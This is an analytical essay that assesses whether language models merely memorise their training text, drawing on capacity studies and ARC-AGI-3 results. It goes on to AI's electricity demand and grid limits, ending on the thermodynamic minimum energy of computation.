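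The team used larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to test a related prediction that, with enough training text, an outsider could no longer tell from a model's loss whether a typical passage was in that text. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty, they predicted a score of 0.55 for the largest model on its largest dataset and measured 0.546. The predictions were less accurate in the middle of the range, where they expected 0.75 and measured 0.71 and 0.66.

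The capacity figure lets us check the "look-up table" comparison with arithmetic. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits. If the irreducible loss is about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token, the training text contains about 39 trillion bits that no general pattern could predict, and the model can hold less than a thousandth of them.

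Larger models still lack the storage to memorise their training text if developers add text as fast as parameters. The Chinchilla recipe uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model of any size 0.18 bits of storage per token, enough for about 7% of the unpredictable content. The storage estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than ten for a model trained this way to hold its whole training text. A large model can still store some famous or frequently copied passages in full, and tests of verbatim recall find them.

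### What it costs to store facts

Facts take far less room to store than text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and city of work. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

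By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Leading models are far larger. If they keep improving as they grow, memorising more textbook facts can hardly be the main reason, unless the smaller models failed to store facts they had room for.

That failure is common because ordinary training text is poorly suited to teaching models facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were filler, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when they saw each fact 100 times. Adding a special marker, similar to a website's name, to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. This small change to the data recovered most of the capacity that a developer might otherwise have sought from a much larger model.

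Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic estimate using real facts. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on a table of companies and on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They defined a model's capacity as the number of facts it can learn while still reproducing at least 95% of them exactly, and found that capacity grew in proportion to the model's size. The models stored almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes through the data, and approached their maximum capacity only after about 1,000 passes.

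The models also stored facts inefficiently, using separate capacity to give a company's registration number from its name and to name the company from its number. Lu and colleagues extrapolate their linear trend to estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data, which they consider almost implausible for ordinary training.

The two estimates conflict less than they appear to. Wikidata contains more separate facts than the number of bits Allen-Zhu and Li count in Wikipedia and the textbooks, and Lu and colleagues mark partly correct answers as wrong. Their extrapolation also spans a more than thousandfold difference in size.

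Even the pessimistic figure is within reach of large developers. If a fact takes 20 tokens to state, 100 passes through Wikidata amount to 30 trillion tokens, and training a model with 1,000 billion parameters on them takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the training run that Epoch AI thinks will likely be possible by 2030. It would still be a wasteful way to reproduce a database. A later section covers designs that keep facts in an external store.

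### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

Memorisation can be part of learning, though the critics treat it as a substitute. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data the best possible learner has to memorise.

He considers classification, such as naming the birds in photographs. A learner has memorised an example's label if it gets the label right after training on that example but would probably get it wrong otherwise. Photographs of birds fall into many narrow groups, such as one species seen from below in poor light. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail.

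In any dataset of n photographs, some groups are represented by a single photograph. That photograph may be an outlier of a kind that will never recur, or it may come from a group that makes up about one photograph in n, in which case similar ones will probably turn up later. The learner cannot tell which from one example. If it ignores all the single examples, it will do badly on the groups that recur, so its best policy is to memorise them all, including the outliers.

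Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not memorising, using a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples in the dataset. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on these examples gets nine in ten of them wrong, which raises its error by about 7 percentage points. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%, so not memorising increases the error by roughly half.

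The proof is about labels and does not directly cover next-word prediction. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts the results as support. The survey notes that nobody knows how well such theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, a learner that memorised less might also generalise less.

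This defence of memorisation gives the critics an argument about the resources scaling requires. Suppose that people ask about a million facts and that the frequency of each follows the same 1/i pattern. The 1,000 most popular facts then answer 52% of the questions, the top 10,000 answer 68%, and the top 100,000 answer 84%. Each tenfold increase in stored facts adds 16 percentage points but takes about ten times the parameters, because the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size. The rarest facts also appear too seldom in ordinary text for a model to store them reliably. For factual knowledge, the multiplicative increase in resources in premise 1 follows from how people use facts, whatever the loss exponents turn out to be.

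### Problems whose answers are not in the text

Models do not have enough storage to have memorised most of their training text, but this does not show how well they handle something new. To measure this, researchers need problems that the training text cannot contain.

The AI researcher François Chollet published one such set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version of the test, argues that models trained only to predict the next word can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. The newest such models still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in training text and computation. On this test, the critics are largely right about pre-training,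 the stage that the scaling laws describe.

The scores rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned at length before answering, not because models had memorised more text. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that methods which do all their task-specific learning while working on a puzzle can beat pre-trained models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes competitive networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training.

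ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything leads to a low score. People can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, on games it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for two harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

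| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for comparisons between companies. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once its harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history.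 OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind with Astra.

On the Standard harness, the best score still rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. With the Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The games' designers built them without words, numbers or familiar symbols, so memorising more text doesn't easily explain these results.

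Scores on mathematics rose too. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, so this score is weaker evidence that the model can solve new problems than the same score would be from a developer without that access.

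Unsolved problems avoid that difficulty. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. If the proof is sound, the model cannot have copied it from its training text, though it may well have combined techniques it had memorised.

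Claims that a model has solved an open problem need checking against the literature. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. Retrieving them was useful, but it doesn't show that the model can solve new problems.

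### Practice on similar problems

A private test does not rule out a subtler form of memorisation, as the ARC Prize Foundation itself explains. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the style of a test, solve them and check the answers with a program, and then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles cover so many of the possibilities that the model has practised on puzzles very similar to nearly all the private ones, without ever having seen the test itself.

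The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's numbers for the colours, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

The third version is harder to prepare for. Its designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. But 25 games are public, and OpenAI was studying the test closely by July. Astra also scored 96.7% in the Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. Heavy practice on similar games could explain that score, but so could an ability to learn new rules quickly and take good notes. Only OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra practised on.

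ARC Prize considers the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks. In its spring paper, the foundation argued that reasoning models do well only where they have enough background knowledge and a program can check the answers. Astra's results weaken the case for such a strict limit, but a program can check these tasks too.

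### Progress that the loss does not record

Most tokens involve no facts or reasoning, but every token counts equally towards the average loss. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a model can lower its loss by improving on easy text while getting worse on hard text. A small fall in the average may also matter more than its size suggests. At Chinchilla's size, 49 times the computation lowers the loss by 0.07 nats per token. That could mean slightly better guesses everywhere, or it could come entirely from one token in a hundred. The loss on those tokens would then have to fall by 7 nats, which is enough to take the right token from a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty.

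Reinforcement learning makes progress depend even less on memorising text. After pre-training, developers give the model problems with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics or programming. The model writes many attempts, a program marks them, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. This training does not reward better predictions of web text, so a model can become much better at mathematics without its pre-training loss falling.

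Longer reasoning at inference can raise a model's score without changing its parameters or its loss on any given text. The same Astra model scored 17.5% on the Standard harness at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. A curve relating loss to computation could not show that difference.

Coveney and Succi use GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, to illustrate diminishing returns. The model relied on size instead of reinforcement learning on long reasoning, and it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. In their account, it wrote better and expressed more empathy but showed no substantial gain in mathematics or science. The example illustrates diminishing returns from pre-training alone fairly well. However, Coveney and Succi leave reasoning models out of their analysis and accept that the loss is an even weaker measure of what such models can do. Their exponents therefore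 describe improvement through pre-training, while much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning on long reasoning.

### What longer reasoning costs

A model can also solve more problems by using more computation when it answers. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines a simple version of this, in which a model attempts each problem many times and succeeds if any attempt is right. The negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, so here too, each further reduction by the same proportion requires multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor.

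The power law comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. If a model solves a given problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. But some problems have a tiny p, and they make up most of the failures once the model has solved the rest. If the share of problems with a success rate below p is p^b, the average failure rate falls roughly as k^(−b). If b were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, halving the failure rate would take about ten times as many attempts. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but hard for a legal opinion.

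In his 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used charts OpenAI had published for o1 to compare longer reasoning with reinforcement learning. By his reading, a gain that takes 100 times as much reasoning at inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning had been a tiny part of their training budgets, but Ord argues that the room for them is running out. He also stresses that training is paid for once, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

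Those multipliers apply only while the model and its software stay the same, and both have been changing quickly. In OpenAI's July test, the two settings that tripled Sol's score also cut the tokens it wrote by a factor of six. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter. More reasoning can also make a whole task cheaper. On the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost about a third less than its run at low effort and scored more than three times as high, presumably because a player that works out the rules wastes fewer moves. One benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule, and most single questions offer no such saving, but these results show that a steep curve for one system is a poor guide to what the next system will cost.

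### What remains of the premise

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) classes the idea that models just memorise their training data as a misconception with some truth in it, since models do compress that data and sometimes repeat it word for word. The idea is more accurate for facts, which models have to store, and rare facts take up far more capacity for each question they help to answer. But it doesn't describe progress in general, because models have room for only a small part of their training text, and many of the largest recent gains are on tasks where stored text is of little use.

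The sceptics' better argument is that models may score highly because they have been trained on a huge number of similar tasks. This possibility matters more for energy use than memorising text does, because developers can keep generating practice problems for as long as they have the computing power to run them, whereas the supply of human writing is finite.

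## How much electricity AI uses and how much can be supplied

Generating practice problems and answering users' questions both take electricity. The standard figures for total use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. The IEA put the 2024 total at 415 terawatt-hours, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The United States accounted for 45% of data-centre use that year, China for 25% and Europe for 15%.

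Only part of this goes to AI, since data centres also store files, stream video and run company software. The growth rates put a rough ceiling on the AI part. Total consumption rose by about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025, while consumption at AI-focused centres rose by 50%. If those centres caused the entire increase, they went from about 140 to 210 terawatt-hours, or 43% of the total. If ordinary data centres grew too, the share was smaller. (Some AI also runs in ordinary centres, which this calculation misses.)

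Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. Running at full capacity for a year, they would use 263 terawatt-hours. Actual use in 2025 was lower, because some of that capacity opened only during the year and chips seldom draw their maximum power.

The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of the world's total, and that consumption at AI-focused data centres will triple by then. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* points out that the IEA had projected 945 terawatt-hours a year earlier. The projection barely changed despite a boom in investment between the two reports, because the IEA thinks shortages of equipment and chips make the more aggressive scenarios less likely.

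### The largest sites

A single data center site can now draw as much power as a large city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. In November 2026 Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, came first at about 1,037 megawatts. xAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

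These estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements. Where Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Elsewhere it infers the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so New Carlisle could plausibly be between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three is uncertain. Cooling and power conversion add roughly another fifth at an Amazon site. But these figures are capacities, and a site does not always run at full load or use all its power for a single model.

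Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028 and New Carlisle to reach 1,925 megawatts that year.

### One training run

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The energy this required depends on how many operations a data centre performs per joule. xAI used Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the computing hardware, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and takes three-quarters of the result because average power is lower than peak power. This gives an average of about 1,280 watts per chip.

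Chips also fall well short of their top speed in practice. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, says that training runs typically achieve 30% to 40% of it. At 35%, the data centre delivers about 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly double that, to a little over 5 × 10¹¹. With the round figure,

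5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule = 10¹⁵ joules ≈ 280 gigawatt-hours

If xAI used only 16-bit numbers at 35% of top speed, the answer would be about 500 gigawatt-hours.

Epoch AI's own estimate is 310 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI assumes the same power per chip but starts from about 246 million chip-hours of running time, which it worked out from details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague, so the two estimates agree within about 10% partly by luck. Over 100 days, 310 gigawatt-hours is an average of 129 megawatts, which falls within EPRI's range of 100 to 150 megawatts for the leading training runs of that period.

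That is several times the "tens of gigawatt-hours" that Coveney and Highfield mention, but still less than the world's data centres use in six hours.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, because developers also run experiments and train models they never release. The Epoch AI overview *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that final runs took less than a quarter of the spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same holds for xAI, and energy use is proportional to spending, developing Grok 4 used more than 1.2 terawatt-hours.

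### One answer

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. The figure covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, machines on standby, and the overhead for cooling and power conversion. It excludes training, the network outside Google's data centres and the user's device.

Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave uses more than that in ten seconds. An average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to raise its energy use by 1%.

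But the median doesn't show how much energy the heaviest uses take. The IEA estimates that video generation, long reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. If one prompt in a hundred took a thousand times as much energy as each of the others, the median would stay at 0.24 watt-hours, but the average would be about 11 times as high. Nobody has comprehensive statistics on how often people use AI this way, which is one reason the IEA wants technology companies to disclose more about their energy use.

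The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Demand depends far more on what new kinds of task people use AI for.

### Why inference now rivals training

At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, about 1.3 trillion prompts would use as much energy as training Grok 4. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a billion people each sent five prompts a day, their prompts would match the training energy in about 260 days. If one in a hundred of those prompts took a thousand times as much energy, it would take only 24 days.

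In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each accounted for roughly a third of AI's power demand. Use has grown quickly since then. The IEA reports that the major providers' active users tripled and their revenue rose fivefold over the past year.

Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from inference, because the model generates its practice attempts with the same kind of computation it uses to answer users. More reinforcement learning therefore means more inference, even before anyone uses the finished model.

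The division of electricity between training models and answering users' questions matters for the grid because a large training run has usually drawn all its power in one place, while a company can spread its users' questions over data centres in many regions.

### What happens if power keeps doubling

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public data on about 500 AI computing clusters and found that the power needs of the leading clusters doubled every year from 2019 to early 2025. The leading cluster in January 2019, a US government machine at Oak Ridge called Summit, needed 13 megawatts. The leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus cluster, needed about 300 megawatts.

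Comparing only those two machines gives slower growth, about 66% a year. The doubling estimate comes from a line fitted to the 57 clusters that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, and its 90% range is 1.6 to 2.2 times a year. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the capacity of all such clusters, though it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Newer evidence does not suggest a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

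The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. A one-gigawatt site that doubled its power use every year would need all of that in about 12 years, since doubling 12 times multiplies by 4,096. It would take just under 10 years if its power use doubled every ten months, and about 16 if it grew 66% a year. The starting size makes little difference, because with yearly doubling a site one-tenth the size would reach that level only about three years later.

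Growth at these rates must therefore end within a decade or two, and EPRI itself calls it "clearly not sustainable in the long term".

The calculation does not show that electricity will be what stops it. Money would probably run out first. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, or $23 per watt. At that price, a cluster using all the world's electricity would cost about $80 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output. Nor does an end to doubling mean an end to progress, since power could keep growing more slowly while chips improve. (Waste heat sets a more distant limit, which the section on endless growth covers.)

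For the next few years, EPRI breaks the growth into its causes:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Training computation has grown 4.2-fold a year. EPRI expects efficiency to improve by 33% to 52% a year and training runs to lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. At the low end of both ranges, the power needed grows 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10), or about 2.9-fold a year. At the high end, it grows about 2.3-fold. EPRI also extends the past trend in power, which is 2.2-fold growth a year, and concludes that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

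The forecast rises faster than the past trend mainly because EPRI expects companies to lengthen their training runs more slowly. EPRI says companies might respond by accepting slower growth in computation instead of building larger clusters. It also did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power. Pilz and colleagues extend their own trend to 9 gigawatts for the leading cluster in 2030, more than any existing industrial site uses. They think companies could probably obtain the two million chips and $200 billion such a cluster would need, but that power will be the main constraint.

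### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

Forecasts of total demand differ partly because some estimate the capacity that companies might want to install, while others estimate the electricity that data centres will use.

| Source | What it covers | Recent level | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | Capacity of US AI data centres | 5 GW | Over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | Power demand of US AI data centres if trends continue | Not stated | Up to 100 GW |
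| EPRI, 2026 | All US data centres | 4–5% of US electricity | 9–17% of US electricity |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres worldwide | 485 TWh a year | 950 TWh a year |

The starting point of 5 gigawatts was probably too low. Epoch AI later estimated worldwide capacity at 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the United States had half of that, as the earlier projection assumed, it had about 15 gigawatts, and capacity is unlikely to have tripled in the few months between the two estimates. From 15 gigawatts, capacity would need to grow only about 27% a year to reach 50 by 2030.

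Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts, running all year, would use 876 terawatt-hours. That is nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use, including for work other than AI. Both forecasts could come true only if much of the American capacity sat idle. Ostrovsky's figure extends a trend in demand, while the IEA allows for delays in construction and equipment.

The newer scenarios in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) lie in between. They are based on data on operating sites, construction in progress and announced plans in each state, and their range for 2030 is 60% higher than in the previous edition. If American electricity use stayed near 4,000 terawatt-hours, data centres would use between 360 and 680 terawatt-hours of it.

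In *AI is going to run out of power*, an article in Transformer, Horton (2026) assumes that the growth from 5 to 50 gigawatts continues at the same rate for another five years. American AI data centres would then reach 500 gigawatts by 2035 and use more electricity in a year than all American customers now buy. This is the same kind of arithmetic as the 12-year calculation, with the same limits as a prediction. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, uses it to argue that companies that want to keep scaling would have to start investing much more in energy infrastructure now.

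### What slows new supply

Most developers of American data centres want a grid connection, and connections are slow. Part of the delay comes from the number of applications, many of them for data centres that will never be built. In Britain, the 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts in total, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand. A grid operator has to decide which of these projects are serious before it can plan lines and power stations for them.

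Many developers are therefore planning to generate their own power from natural gas. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and Horton reports that buyers of large ones now commonly wait more than five years. AI data centres are also hard for a gas plant to supply, because their load can change by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant must be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves. When the IEA checked by satellite, developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracks. The IEA expects on-site gas to power between 15 and 27 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

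The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data-centre operators have agreed to buy power from 45 gigawatts of planned small modular reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024. These agreements are conditional, and few of the reactors are likely to run before the 2030s. Technology companies also signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025.

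Some in the energy industry propose private networks of solar panels and batteries, which manufacturers can produce quickly. Horton thinks this could work for data centres of 100 megawatts but not for gigawatt sites. Any large network, private or public, needs high-voltage transformers. Manufacturers build these to order and have recently taken five years or more to deliver them.

Transformer makers could shorten the wait by expanding, but they are cautious because the last boom ended in factory closures. American companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but the expected demand didn't appear. ABB, one of the largest transformer manufacturers, closed factories and cut a tenth of the staff in its transformer business. A factory built for AI could also close if investors lose interest or governments agree to slow AI development.

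Local opposition adds to the delay. New York State imposed a moratorium on new data centres in the summer of 2026, and two members of Congress have proposed a federal one for sites above 20 megawatts. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked near xAI's Colossus data centre after the company installed gas turbines there.

Some of these delays have already appeared. Companies planned to open 12 gigawatts of large American campuses in 2026, but only a third of that was under construction, according to the Bloomberg count that Horton cites. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The sites that open quickly presumably ordered their equipment early, found a spare grid connection or used portable turbines. Horton says that portable turbines are taking longer to get as more companies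 want them.

### Firm power in the right place

In the near term, the problem is mostly one of timing and location. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin told Live Science that large campuses are growing too fast for grid upgrades and officials to keep up, especially in rural areas that developers choose for cheap land. Clustering makes this worse. Jens Förderer of the University of Mannheim gives the example of Northern Virginia, where many large data centres draw on the same local grid. Data centres can therefore overwhelm a county's substation even if they use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, as the IEA projects.

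Grids also have to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of their capacity stands idle at other times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times. For a site at full load, that equals switching off for 22 hours a year. This is technically difficult because training needs a steady supply, and operators do not want expensive chips to stop. Batteries could cover some of those hours, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

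Companies can also divide a training run between sites. Google has trained its Gemini models in several metropolitan areas at once, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, which requires a great deal of fibre-optic cable and loses some efficiency. No single power station or local grid has to supply all the electricity, though the total energy used is no lower. This matters because the largest American power plant can generate only about 7 gigawatts.

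Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up, mainly because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million in total. At the electricity prices it assumes, between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power bill was $25 million to $62 million. If the price of electricity doubled, training would cost 5% to 13% more. A company that can afford the chips will usually pay that, and may outbid other customers. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices rose by 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, though some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts.

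Buyers cannot immediately get a transformer that takes five years to arrive by paying more for it. This is the strongest reason to doubt Ostrovsky's forecast for the largest sites. It is an even stronger objection for the 2030s, when another tenfold increase would need factories and power lines that nobody has yet ordered. But the objection is about how fast supply can grow, so Premise 4 holds in the sense that supply is limited in any given year. Those limits could slow scaling well before 2035, whether or not the world has a shortage of energy.

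## What thermodynamics forbids and what it leaves open

A shortage of power stations and electrical transformers would matter less if chips kept needing less energy for the same work. According to premise 3 of the case against scaling, that cannot go on indefinitely, because computation requires a minimum amount of energy. Physics does set a minimum for erasing information, but not for storing it or computing with it, and today's machines use far more energy than the minimum for erasure.

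### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument in 1961. We can model a memory cell as a box with one particle in it. The cell holds a 0 when the particle is in the left half and a 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the cell means resetting it to 0 regardless of what it held, so two possible starting states lead to one final state.

The laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so two different starting states of the particle and its surroundings can never lead to exactly the same final state. If the cell no longer shows which state it started in, the difference must remain in the random motion, or heat, of the atoms around it.

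The minimum follows from entropy, which is k ln W for a system that could be in any of W equally likely microscopic states. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The reset halves W for the cell, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, the surroundings must therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit mentioned earlier.

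D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, use a more general form:

minimum heat = kT ln 2 × (H(input) − H(output))

H is the information in bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Two random inputs carry 2 bits, but the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so it carries only 0.81 bits. An AND gate that discards its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A NOT gate has no such minimum, because its output always reveals its input.

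The limit applies only to a device that works in a cycle, clearing its memory so that it can use it again. The value it erases must also be unpredictable, because a device that holds two copies of a bit can use one to clear the other without any minimum heat. An ideal, very slow process would release kT ln 2, and faster processes release more.

### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in the 1970s that a computer can compute without erasing anything. It can keep every intermediate result, copy the final answer into blank memory, and run the computation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state. Every step is logically reversible, meaning its output determines its input, so Landauer's minimum does not apply.

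Copying can avoid the minimum too, as Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi prove in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. They start with a register of n zeros and flip each bit whose matching bit in the data is 1, which leaves a perfect copy of the data in the register. Repeating the operation would restore the zeros, so the copying erases no information and can release arbitrarily little heat. By this accounting, a machine could learn any number of bits per joule.

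If the machine has to produce the blank register by clearing used memory, it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for every unpredictable bit, and the limit applies again. The time required also grows without bound as the heat approaches zero. Reversible methods exist for the kind of training language models undergo, as D'Ambrosia and colleagues mention, but practical chips work irreversibly. A later section covers attempts to build reversible chips.

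### What learning costs in heat

Other physicists have looked for a link between heat and what a system learns. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider any system that responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule in a fluctuating cell. The system's state carries some information about the signal's present value, which they call memory, and some about its next value, which they call predictive power. Each time the signal changes, the average energy lost is

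dissipated work = kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power)

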